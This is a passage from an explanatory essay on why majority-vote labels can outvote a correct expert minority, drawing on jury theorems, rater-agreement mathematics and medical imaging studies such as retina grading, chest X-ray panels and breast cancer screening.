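# When a minority of experts is right and the majority or the model is wrong

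## What does it mean for a minority of experts to be right?

Hospitals, courts and research groups often have to answer questions without an answer key, such as whether an image shows a fracture or whether a document is relevant to a lawsuit. They usually ask several trained people and keep the answer that most of them give. AI developers do the same on a large scale, because they need answered questions to train and test their systems. The method is cheap and mostly sensible, but occasionally only one person has the right answer and the others outvote them.

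Suppose three radiologists read the same chest X-ray alone. Two see nothing wrong, and the third reports a thin crack in a rib. The research database records "no fracture". *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar real case, in which radiologists missed a broken rib on an X-ray but quickly accepted it once a colleague pointed it out.

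The recorded answer, "no fracture", is the *label*. Each radiologist is a *rater*, meaning anyone who gives labels, and an expert rater is one with professional training in the subject. The label came from a *majority vote*, a rule that records the answer most raters gave independently. If researchers then use the label to evaluate other raters or software, it becomes part of their *reference standard*, the set of labels they treat as true. Machine learning papers tend to call this "ground truth", although the labels can be wrong. In this case, researchers would mark a program wrong for finding the crack and right for missing it.

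After a vote, some teams review the disagreement, by discussing it or bringing in another judge, until they have a final label. This review is called *adjudication*. If our three radiologists had adjudicated, the third could have pointed to the rib, and the label might well have been different.

An expert who reports a broken rib and is outvoted belongs to a *correct minority* if later evidence shows that the rib was broken. Until then, we know only that she disagreed with the majority. She may have found a fracture or mistaken a harmless shadow for one.

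The majority's agreement doesn't settle who is right either. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) explains why with a distinction from measurement theory. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it is correct. Agreement among raters is evidence of reliability, but raters can agree perfectly and all be wrong because they misread the same instruction or started from the same false assumption. A mistake that several raters make on one item for the same reason is a *shared error*. The field's jargon partly reflects this, since researchers often call an expert's answer a "gold label" and a label pooled from several raters' answers a "silver" one.

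### Three kinds of disagreement

A minority can be right only if the question has a correct answer, and it is less clear that one exists for many of the questions raters answer than for a question about a rib.

Sometimes a rater makes a mistake, such as overlooking a crack, misunderstanding the instructions or clicking the wrong box. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) defines such errors as labels that raters assign for invalid reasons. In these cases the item has a correct answer, and one rater out of three may have missed it, or two. Agreement between two raters is often good evidence that they are right, but it doesn't prove that they are.

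Sometimes the item or the guideline is ambiguous. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided ...". A rater marking names could label Berlin a place or an organisation, and both answers are fine until the guideline covers city names that stand for governments. The item can also lack information. A comment that contains a reclaimed slur may or may not be hate speech, depending on who wrote it, and the rater sees only the text. In our X-ray example, the guideline might not mention old, healed fractures. The rater who marks one and the two who leave it out would then have read the guideline differently, and neither reading would be wrong.

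Raters also sometimes disagree because they hold different values. If one rater finds a joke offensive and two don't, all three may have reported their judgements accurately. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats this kind of disagreement as "signal" worth recording, unlike the "noise" from human mistakes and muddled methods.

A minority can be right in the strict sense only when the disagreement comes from a mistake. There can also be good reasons to keep minority labels in the other cases. For example, a dataset about offensiveness should reflect more than the most common sensibility. But these reasons are about representing people and don't make the majority's label false.

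*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty caused by imperfect labelling, which more raters or better training can reduce, from uncertainty caused by limited information, which even adjudication generally can't remove. Suppose nobody could tell from this image whether the rib is broken. If the label is a claim about the patient, one of the two answers is false, and a later scan could show that the lone radiologist was right. If the label is a claim about what the image shows, the correct answer was "can't tell" and all three radiologists were wrong. So we need to know what the label is about before asking who was right. A dissenter can also be right by luck on an item like this, so one success is very little evidence of her skill.

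How often a disagreement reflects somebody's mistake depends heavily on the task. The raters for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxicity in comments, later classified their own disagreements. They had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside cases in which they accepted each other's answers as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question, and most of the remaining disagreement was subjective. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), reviewing earlier classifications, reports that Sandri and colleagues (2023) also found that subjectivity was the main source of disagreement in offensive-language data.

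I expect mistakes to make up more of the disagreement about broken ribs, but I wouldn't rely on comparisons between published figures, because researchers define the categories differently.

 *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), for example, puts unclear guidelines and careless raters under one heading, and ambiguous text under another.

### How to show that a dissenter was right

The strongest support for a dissenter is *outside evidence*, meaning evidence of the truth that does not come from raters judging the same item, such as a biopsy, a later scan or a proof. Two studies of chest X-ray software show why it matters. *Performance and educational training of radiographers in lung nodule or mass detection* used CT scans to validate which of 100 X-rays came from patients with a nodule or mass, so a reader who is alone in spotting one can turn out to be right. In *Utilizing ChatGPT for Curriculum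 Learning*, three radiologists with more than ten years' experience read the images independently, and the majority's answer was defined as the truth about whether a pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) was present. A radiologist who disagreed with the other two was therefore counted as wrong, even if they had read the image correctly.

Outside evidence can establish what was the case, but not that the dissenter had good grounds for her answer, as the faint crack shows. A scan taken several weeks later may also show an injury that happened in between. And the evidence may exist for only some patients. Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, in *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the example of a study that relies on autopsies for patients who have died and on a panel of experts for those still alive. For most items there is no outside evidence.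 Harvey and colleagues point out that nobody would need raters if the truth were available for every item.

The next sign that a minority is right is an argument that persuades the people who disagreed. A good argument points to something they can check for themselves, such as a visible line on the bone or a clause in a contract. Duggan and colleagues report a case in which a lone radiologist persuaded the rest of the panel by measuring the heart against the width of the chest. But persuasion shows only that the raters changed their minds, which they may also do because a colleague is senior or because they want to go home. In the same study, two panels discussed one possible pneumothorax and reached opposite conclusions. One of them must have been wrong, but without a CT scan no one could tell which.

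The verdict of a more specialised panel is weaker evidence still. If three chest specialists side with our third radiologist against her two colleagues, we have good reason to believe her, but the specialists are looking at the same image and may be misled by the same shadow. A verdict without reasons also gives other people nothing to check, so it ranks below an argument. This part of the ranking is debatable, because three specialists who judged independently might well be better evidence than two tired generalists who gave in.

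Weakest of all is a later change of opinion. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, ran an experiment that shows both what it offers and where it fails. Four raters, three of them presumably as fallible as the fourth,

 
labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later they saw everyone's reasons without names, their own included, and judged whether each one made sense. They stood by about 89% of their own 1,933 explained labels. Still, on 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) there was a label that nobody who had given it would now defend.

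One of these items concerns the price of newspaper preprints. In the first sentence they cost perhaps as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and in the second they can cost as much as $5. One rater thought the first sentence made the second true. On a second look all four raters rejected this, including the one who had written it, so here the dissenter was wrong. Another rater had answered that the first sentence made the second false, and later dropped that answer too, although two of the three colleagues found it reasonable. This change of mind doesn't establish which opinion was better. It shows that the rater was unsure or had learned something, but the rater had also just read everybody else's reasons and may have been persuaded by them. In conventional adjudication, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues describe it, a label that a rater gives up in order to reach agreement counts as an error, so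 a dissenter who gives in is recorded as mistaken even if she was right.

### How reference standards are made

In practice, most reference standards for medical images come from people looking at the images. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) covers the published evidence on 36 AI devices that analyse eye images and have regulatory approval in Europe, Australia or the United States. Researchers had used 167 datasets to measure the devices' diagnostic accuracy. Typically, experienced raters had labelled the same images that the device received. Only a small subset of the datasets also used other information, such as a clinical eye examination or a different imaging protocol.

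One rater labelled 29 of the datasets (17%), two raters labelled 43 (26%), and three or more labelled 41 (25%). The studies didn't specify how many raters labelled the remaining 54, about a third. A rater can be outvoted only if there are at least three, so only a quarter of these datasets are known to have had enough raters for a minority. But where only one rater labelled the data, a second might have disagreed and been right.

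The teams also settled disagreements in different ways. Some discussed them until they reached consensus, some took a majority vote, and some asked a senior clinician to decide. A few studies with a single rater reviewed only the images on which the rater and the device disagreed, so any mistake they both made went uncorrected. Most studies gave the raters' profession, but many described their experience only with a phrase like "trained graders" or "experts", so it is hard to tell whether the person who settled a dispute knew more than the raters who disagreed.

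Other areas of medicine are similar. Kellerhuis and colleagues examined 318 studies from 2012 to 2022 that tested a diagnostic method against a panel of experts, most often three. In 33% of the studies, the experts judged independently and a rule combined their answers. In 27% they discussed every case, in 11% they discussed only the disputed ones, and in 8% another expert broke the tie. For 21% the procedure was unclear. Only 5% of the studies recorded how sure the experts were at the end, so the data usually don't show whether a verdict was confident or grudging. Some studies excluded the patients on whom the panel disagreed. Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly advise against this, because removing the hard cases makes a test look more accurate. It also removes every case in which a correct minority could have been found.

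Text datasets rely more openly on majority voting. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviewed 591 publications that introduced such datasets. Among those where adjudication applied, 34% used majority voting and 14% had a skilled person decide the final labels. Hardly any used a statistical model that gives more weight to more reliable raters, and for 46% the method was unknown.

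Managers of AI data work often have no reference standard for grading raters, so they compare the raters with each other. Klie and colleagues describe how managers can estimate a rater's performance from how far she deviates from the majority vote, and then retrain her, send her work back or remove her from the team. *CROWDLAB* (2022) scores each rater by combining her agreement with the consensus label and a measure of how well her labels fit a classifier's predictions. This gives a dissenter a better score when the classifier assigns her answers a high probability, but a classifier trained on the majority's labels may have learned their mistakes too. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers often treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay large numbers of raters, even though widespread disagreement more likely points to an unclear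 task. A rater's *agreement score* is the share of items on which her label matches the majority's or a model's, so marking a real crack that the others missed lowers it as much as marking one that doesn't exist.

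## Why does the right answer get outvoted?

The usual argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Take a question with two possible answers and an odd number of raters, n. Suppose each rater answers correctly with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is then

Σ C(n, h) · p^h · (1 − p)^(n − h), added up over every h greater than n/2.

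Here h is the number of raters who answer correctly, and C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick h raters out of n. Condorcet's theorem is that if p is greater than one half, this probability rises toward 1 as the panel grows.

If five raters are each right 60% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 34.6%, exactly four 25.9%, and all five 7.8%. The majority is therefore right about 68% of the time, more often than any single rater. A majority of 25 such raters would be right 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 would be right 98% of the time.

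But p can also be below one half. If each of the five raters is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives the majority about a 32% chance of being right, which is worse than a single rater. With 25 raters the chance falls to 15%, and List (2002) notes in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* that it tends to zero as the panel grows. On an item like this, hiring more raters makes the wrong label more likely. It also makes the label look more trustworthy, because a 60–40 split among a hundred people looks much less like chance than a 3–2 split among five.

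When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, or lose to one popular mistake. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, derive a limit for the second case. They study language models that answer the same question many times and keep the most frequent answer. Let p₁ be the probability that a single response is correct, and pₖ the probability of a particular wrong answer that is more common. With N independent responses, the chance that the vote picks the correct answer is at most

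e^(−N(√pₖ − √p₁)²).

Suppose 30% of responses are right, 50% make the same mistake and 20% say something else. The correct answer then wins the vote at most 8% of the time with 100 responses, and at most 0.6% with 200. With five responses the limit is 88%, which is too loose to be useful, but it shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows. The same mathematics applies to people who answer independently.

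A rater's average accuracy doesn't tell us whether, under the theorem, adding raters will help or hurt on a particular item. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on nine tenths of the items and 40% of the time on the rest. Their overall accuracy is 85%, so a manager might hire more of them. A majority vote of three raters would be 91% accurate, and a vote of seven would be close to 93%. Beyond seven raters, accuracy falls towards 90%, because a very large panel gets every ordinary item right and every hard one wrong, even though about 40% of its raters answer each hard item correctly.

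The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a condition under which adding voters keeps helping. Items that voters get right 60% of the time must be at least as common as items they get right 40% of the time, and the same must hold for 70% and 30%, and so on. My example does not meet this condition. Even when the condition holds, a large panel is not certain to be right if some items mislead most voters.

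### Why raters make the same mistake

Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, votes can be statistically dependent even when no voter influences another, because the voters may have the same evidence, concepts and methods, or may even be sitting in the same hot room. If one of them is wrong, it is more likely that something has misled the others too.

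One likely reason is that the experts had the same training. Suppose a course teaches radiologists that a faint line at a certain spot is usually a blood vessel. This advice works for most patients, but everyone who took the course may dismiss the line when it is a cracked rib. Adding another radiologist from the same course won't help much.

The raters also usually look at the same image. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, show how shared evidence changes Condorcet's theorem. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and the jurors see no innocent explanation for it. Adding jurors can correct individual misreadings of the evidence, but however large the jury, its accuracy can only approach the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

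For example, suppose 5% of X-rays would mislead even an ideal reader, and each radiologist agrees with the ideal reader 80% of the time. One radiologist is then right 77% of the time and a panel of five 90% of the time, but no panel can do better than 95%. A dissenter who is right about one of the misleading X-rays is right by luck. She may have overlooked a harmless shadow that looks exactly like a fracture.

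In other cases the evidence is in the image, but most raters miss it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't mention it, although eye tracking showed that 12 had looked directly at it. A radiologist picked at random had a 17% chance of reporting the gorilla, and a random panel of three had only a 6% chance of including at least two who reported it.

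The radiologists were looking for bright nodules, and the gorilla was dark. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews similar cases. In one study, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists looking for melanoma missed signs of iron poisoning from a metal object. In another, neuroradiologists doing routine readings missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists who knew which kind of lesion to look for found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

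Hults and colleagues caution that many studies don't establish why experts missed something. The experts may have been distracted, or may have stopped searching after the first finding. But if everyone missed it because they were looking for something else, Hults and colleagues suggest adding a reviewer with different expectations or a different task. For a labelling team, such a reviewer could be more useful than another rater with the same instructions.

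*Enhancing mitosis quantification and detection in meningiomas with computational digital pathology* shows that voting reduces false alarms much more than missed findings. Participants marked dividing cells in images of meningiomas, which are tumours of the membranes around the brain. The average participant found 67% of the dividing cells, and 75% of their marks were correct. When groups of 37 voted, 97% of the marks were correct, but the groups found only 72% of the dividing cells, less than the 76% that the two best participants achieved. This is probably because people raise false alarms in different places but overlook the same difficult cells.

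The right answer can also be outvoted when raters share a reasonable belief that misleads them in a particular case. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals and laypeople to guess the price range of 90 twentieth-century artworks. Both groups strongly favoured prices below $30,000. This is a sensible guess about an unfamiliar work because most art is cheap, but a vote counts the same belief once for every voter. For a $100,000 artwork, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time.

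The same problem can produce a unanimous error about an X-ray. Suppose 10% of X-rays show a fracture, and each radiologist's impression of an image is right 80% of the time. A radiologist who thinks she sees a fracture should allow for how rare fractures are, and Bayes' rule then puts the probability of a fracture at only 31%, so she votes "no fracture". If five radiologists independently have the same impression, all five reasonably vote "no fracture". Yet if they combined their impressions and counted the 10% base rate only once, they would put the probability of a fracture at 99%.

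Finally, the right answer can lose without any shared error if one rater is much better than the others. Suppose a specialist who is right 95% of the time joins two generalists who are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right only 89% of the time, because the generalists wrongly outvote the specialist on about 8.6% of items and correct her on about 2.5%. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of spinal imaging, cites experiments on visual perception in which groups of very unequal skill did worse than their best member, and research on breast and skin cancer diagnosis with similar results. A manager who knew how good each rater was could give the specialist more weight, which is the idea behind statistical models of rater skill.

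### Why confidence is a poor guide

A simpler idea is to ask raters how sure they are and give the confident ones more weight. If the lone radiologist is certain and her colleagues are guessing, perhaps her answer should override theirs. This works only if people who are right tend to be more confident than people who are wrong.

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), Koriat had participants answer two-choice questions alone and rate their confidence in each answer. He rescaled the ratings so that people who are always confident wouldn't dominate. He then grouped the participants into hypothetical pairs and, for each question, kept the answer of the more confident member.

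In the first experiment, 38 students judged which of two briefly shown displays contained an odd item. Within each pair of students, the more confident answer was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member's answers. In the second, 60 students compared the areas and populations of European countries. For areas, the more confident answer was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the better member's. So choosing the more confident answer helps on ordinary questions.

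Koriat then reanalysed two experiments in which students judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. The materials deliberately included 24 pairs, out of 80, that mislead most people. On the other 56, the more confident member was right 85.9% of the time and the better individual 82.5%. On the misleading pairs, the more confident member was right only 19.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the better individual and 25.2% for the worse one. Choosing the *less* confident member would have worked best on these pairs, giving the right answer 31.9% of the time.

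General-knowledge questions gave a similar but weaker result. On 13 questions that misled most of the students, the more confident member was right 19.2% of the time and the better individual 23.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Koriat found a clearer difference in the confidence ratings on these questions, which averaged 65.9% for students who were right and 70.6% for students who were wrong. On questions that most students got right, the students who were right were more confident than those who were wrong.

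Koriat argues that people answer by drawing on a few of the considerations that come to mind, and feel confident if these point the same way. Other people draw on much the same considerations, so the popular answer tends to feel right to those who give it, whether or not it is. For example, someone who confidently names Sydney rather than Canberra as the capital of Australia may be relying on Sydney's fame, like everyone else. In such a case, giving confident answers more weight increases the majority's lead.

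These were students answering two-choice questions, not experts labelling scans, and choosing between two people isn't the same as weighting a whole panel's votes. Prelec and colleagues did test votes weighted by confidence. When they asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes, and weighting didn't change the result because the minority who said no were about as confident as the majority. But across the 290 questions for which they measured confidence, their reported error reductions imply that weighted voting made about 15% fewer errors than a simple majority. They also prove that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer.

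Choosing the less confident rater isn't a solution either, because it would make answers worse on all the ordinary items. Responding to Koriat's results in *The Psychologist*, Ralph Hertwig asked whether any cues could reveal in advance which questions mislead the crowd. Without such cues, a manager wouldn't know when to choose the less confident rater.

### What an agreement score measures

Shared errors also distort the scores that managers use to grade raters. Suppose a reference standard is wrong on 10% of items. Rater A is right on all of those and wrong on another 5%. She is 95% accurate but disagrees with the reference on 15% of items, so her agreement score is 85%. Rater B copies the reference, including its mistakes. He is only 90% accurate but scores 100%, so a manager who goes by agreement scores would keep him over Rater A.

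On a task with two possible answers, a rater agrees with the reference if both are right or both are wrong. If p is the rater's accuracy, q is the reference's accuracy and b is the share of items on which both are wrong, the agreement score is

p + q − 1 + 2b.

The value of b is zero for Rater A and 10% for Rater B. If two raters are equally accurate, the one who shares more of the reference's errors gets the higher score.

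If the rater's errors are independent of the reference's, b equals (1 − p)(1 − q), and the score becomes

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Against the same reference, a rater who is 95% accurate would score 86%, and one who is 90% accurate would score 82%. A perfect rater would score only 90%, because she would disagree with every wrong label. So if somebody scores above 90%, more than half of their mistakes must also appear in the reference. Managers could use this to test for copying, but they rarely know how accurate their reference is.

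Even so, agreement scores are useful. They are cheap, because nobody has to order a biopsy or wait for a later scan. They also catch careless work, since a rater who clicks at random on a two-answer task scores about 50% however good or bad the reference is. And among competent raters who err independently, most lone dissent is error. Condorcet worked out how likely the majority is to be right after a given vote. If m is the number of votes by which it won, the probability is

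p^m / (p^m + (1 − p)^m).

When three raters who are each 90% accurate split 2–1, the dissenter is right 10% of the time. When five such raters split 4–1, the dissenter is right about once in 700 cases.

List shows that Condorcet's formula leaves out how common each answer is. Suppose 10% of X-rays show a fracture and three radiologists, each 80% accurate, vote only on what they see. If one reports a fracture and two don't, the dissenter is right only about 3% of the time. But if two report a fracture and one doesn't, the dissenter is right 69% of the time, because fractures are rare.

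Real data also support the general case for agreement. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019) found that in breast and skin cancer diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and general knowledge, people whose decisions resembled other people's tended to be more accurate. Votes can make good references, too. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) found that each of three voting rules caught more cancers in mammography than single radiologists did.

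On a two-answer task, an agreement score ranks two raters correctly if the better one's lead in accuracy is more than twice the other's lead in errors shared with the reference. This always holds if the reference is right more often than not and both raters' errors are independent of its errors. The raters also need to label enough items, and the items must be the same or equally hard, or the rater with harder X-rays will look worse. If our raters with 95% and 90% accuracy each label a different set of 200 items, the worse one will get the higher score roughly one time in eight, even with independent errors.

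Independence is the hardest condition to check. Raters may not be independent of the reference if they learned from the people who made it, and they aren't independent if they can see its answer before giving their own. A rater's own vote shouldn't count towards the reference either, because her mistakes can then end up in it.

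## When has a lone reader been right in medical imaging?

Among competent raters who err independently, a lone dissenter is almost always wrong. Doctors who read images share training and habits, so they may not err independently, and researchers have to measure how often a dissenter is right. Some have let a panel discuss its disagreements and recorded which answers changed. Others have waited to see which patients turned out to be ill. Patient outcomes are much stronger evidence, but the discussions show more clearly why one reader sees what two colleagues miss.

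### What retina specialists changed after a discussion

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina. Doctors grade the damage from photographs as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, the stage at which fragile new vessels grow. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, collected 1,958 photographs, of which 1,813 were clear enough to grade. Three retina specialists each graded the photographs alone. They then met to discuss every photograph they had disagreed on, until all three accepted a grade.

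The final grade matched the majority's initial grade on 1,700 photographs. The specialists changed the other 113, about 6%, raising 97 grades and lowering 16. The final consensus contained 210 cases of moderate or worse disease. The majority had found 185 of them (88.1%), while individual specialists had found between 74% and 82%. The majority had graded 22 of the 25 cases it missed as showing no disease at all. The specialists also downgraded 10 of the 195 photographs that the majority had graded as moderate or worse.

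The panel discussed only disputed photographs, so at least one specialist must have disagreed about each of the 113. There may have been fewer than 113 correct dissenters, though. For example, two specialists might have graded a photograph as healthy and the third as mild before all three settled on moderate. The dissenter would then have been closer to the final grade than the other two, but would not have matched it.

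Three general ophthalmologists also graded the same photographs, and their majority differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 of them. A retina specialist reviewed these and noted a likely cause for each. The most common, with 69 cases (36%), was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that looks like a red dot. In 39 cases (20%), the two groups seemed to disagree about whether a mark was a lesion or an artifact, such as dust on the lens, and the ophthalmologists had given the higher grade in 33 of those. In another 30 (16%), they seemed to disagree about whether a dot was a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage, which can make the difference between mild and moderate disease. The consensus grade was higher in 16 of these cases and lower in 14.

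So the majority was wrong in both directions, overlooking faint dots and mistaking dust for disease. Dust can cause shared errors because the same speck can appear in many photographs from one camera and mislead the same readers each time.

The choice of reference standard also affected how good an AI model appeared to be. Krause and colleagues trained models to detect mild or worse disease and measured them by a score that is 1 if the model ranks every diseased eye above every healthy one, and 0.5 if it ranks them at random. With sharper images, the model's score rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus grades, but by only about 0.01 against the majority's grades. At the lowest resolution, a microaneurysm may fill a single pixel or less. A model that detected microaneurysms in sharper images would have been marked wrong wherever the majority had missed them, which probably explains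 most of the difference between the two gains.

The study can't show that the consensus was correct. The final grades are the opinions of the same three specialists whose votes they replaced, and nobody checked them against another kind of retinal imaging. The specialists also agreed on more precise definitions of the grades as they went along, so some of the "corrections" reflect the new definitions. Discussion might also push grades upwards, because it is easier to point at a red dot, even a harmless one, than to prove that nothing is there.

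### Detection, threshold and classification

Duggan and colleagues gave 1,100 chest X-rays to two separate panels and compared the results, a check that the retina study lacked. Three radiologists from each panel read every X-ray alone, looking for six findings, and then exchanged anonymous written comments about their disagreements. They settled 88% of those disagreements within two rounds.

The radiologists disagreed for three main reasons. In a *detection* disagreement, one reader notices something the others missed, such as a thin fracture. In a *threshold* disagreement, they all see the same thing but differ on whether it is real or serious enough to count. For example, one radiologist may consider slightly hazy lungs normal, while another sees mild oedema (fluid in the lungs). In a *classification* disagreement, they all see, for example, a white patch but disagree on whether it is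 an infection or fluid.

The reason for a disagreement largely predicted how it ended. Disputes about fractures were all about detection, and Duggan and colleagues found that they almost always ended with "present", even if only one radiologist had reported the fracture at first. Disputes about oedema were mainly about thresholds, and most ended with "absent". The second panel withdrew 33 of the 116 cases of oedema it had initially called positive. A radiologist who missed a fracture can see it once a colleague points it out, but pointing doesn't help much when everyone has already seen the haze and they disagree about whether it counts as oedema.

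In classification disputes, often neither side was fully right. Radiologists on the first panel disagreed in 51 cases about whether they were seeing oedema or another kind of opacity (a white patch). They eventually settled on the other opacity in 20 cases, oedema in 11, both in 15 and neither in 5. By the panel's later judgement, a vote between the two answers would have produced a wrong label in the 20 cases it settled as both or neither, whichever side had won.

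Nodules involved all three problems, and discussion made the two panels agree slightly less about them. Most nodules that the majority had called absent kept that label, but the second panel often chose a "hedge" option instead, which the researchers counted as positive.

The table compares three ways to combine three readings into one label. The numbers are Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between the two panels. It is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when their agreement is no better than chance.

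| Finding | Main source of disagreement | Majority vote | One positive reading is enough | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | Detection | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | Detection, with many ambiguous cases | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Enlarged heart | Threshold | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Oedema | Threshold | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Airspace opacity | Classification | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
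| Nodule | All three | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

For fractures, accepting any single positive reading did as well as discussion and clearly better than a majority vote, and it took no extra time. This makes sense if radiologists often overlook fractures but rarely report one that isn't there. For opacities and nodules, the same rule did much worse than voting because it lets the reader with the lowest threshold for reporting a finding decide every label. Duggan and colleagues recommend the one-reader rule for fractures, and clearer definitions followed by discussion for oedema and enlarged hearts. For opacities and nodules, they say a majority vote may be enough, but another type of scan may be necessary.

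These recommendations assume that agreement between panels is a good guide to accuracy, an assumption Duggan and colleagues couldn't check because they had no CT scans.

A radiologist's threshold for flagging a mammogram can also shift without any change in the images. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, that other radiologists had already read during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The screening radiologists had flagged 241 of the 379 cancers and raised 17 false alarms. The study radiologists, working without AI, flagged 318 cancers and raised 126 false alarms, probably because they expected more cancer and not because they were better at seeing it. A reader who expects more cancer needs less evidence to call something suspicious, and that alone will put her in a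 correct minority more often, as well as in a wrong one.

A reference standard can still depend partly on opinion even when a CT scan settles whether a patient has a fracture. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) used CT to establish which patients had each of seven abnormalities. Some of these can't be seen on an ordinary X-ray, where organs overlap and soft tissues look alike, so radiologists then judged whether each confirmed abnormality was visible on the X-ray. Otherwise, the researchers would have penalized readers for missing abnormalities that no one could have seen.

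### What later cancers show about lone readers

Breast screening provides the best data on lone readers. In England and Norway, two readers independently examine each mammogram and decide whether the woman should return for more tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration or consensus, which can overrule the reader who was right. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and follow-up can reveal cancers that everyone missed.

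In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (2026), Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues analysed mammogram readings for 401,682 women in England. They counted a woman as having cancer if doctors found it after this screening, up to and including the next one. The figures below come from adding up their tables.

| Readers' decisions | Women | Women with cancer | Share |
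|---|---|---|---|
| Both recalled her | 12,667 | 3,251 | 25.7% |
| Only one recalled her | 14,262 | 680 | 4.8% |
| Neither recalled her | 374,753 | 2,925 | 0.8% |

A reader who recalled a woman against a colleague's judgement was right in about one case in 21. In the other 20, no cancer appeared. But a recall is only a request for more tests, and a 5% chance of cancer may well justify one. Even when both readers wanted to recall a woman, she usually didn't have cancer.

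The lone reader's judgment had some predictive value, since cancer was six times as common among these women as among those neither reader recalled. Part of that gap may exist because some of these women later had tests that found cancers early. Quinn and colleagues had no later data for about 10% of the women, so the true numbers are probably somewhat higher.

Lone recalls were right less often at a woman's first screening, when 2.4% preceded a cancer diagnosis, than at later screenings, when 6.3% did and the readers could usually compare the image with an older one. The second reader's lone recalls were also right twice as often as the first reader's, 6.6% against 3.3%. Batohi, Rahim and colleagues (2013) found a similar pattern in London in *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography*. The second reader had spotted 69%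 of the 57 cancers on which the two disagreed. English guidelines recommend pairing inexperienced readers with experienced ones. If the experienced reader tends to go second, that could explain the difference, but neither dataset shows whether this is so.

The last row of the table shows a limit to improving labels by listening to dissenters. Over four times as many cancers occurred among women whom neither reader had recalled as among women whom only one had recalled. Many of the tumours in the first group were probably invisible or didn't exist yet, but both readers missed the rest, so there was no dissent that could have corrected those labels.

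In Norway, two readers score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious), and a consensus meeting discusses any woman who gets a 2 ("probably benign") or higher from either reader. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (2022), Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues followed 487,118 women for two years. For 35,818 of them, only one of the two readers gave a score of 2 or higher. The meetings recalled 8,810 of these women, and doctors found cancer in 697, or 23% of all the cancers found at that screening. The share was only 8.5% in Batohi and colleagues' audit, but lone finds are bound to be more common where a reader can flag a woman on such weak suspicion.

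The Norwegian meetings cleared the other 27,008 women whom only one reader had flagged. Of these women, 97 developed an *interval cancer*, one that appears between screenings, and the next screening found cancer in 243 more. If their risk had been the same as that of women neither reader flagged, we would expect roughly 150 cancers rather than 340. The overruled reader may therefore have noticed an early tumour, or at least breast tissue in which tumours are more likely, in perhaps 190 cases. Even if we credit the reader with all 340, only about 3% of lone flags were right.

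The cancers that only one reader flagged were also smaller than those that both flagged (median diameter 11 mm versus 14 mm), and fewer had spread to the lymph nodes. The size difference is consistent with one reader sometimes not seeing the tumour, since small tumours are easier to overlook.

### One reader against three

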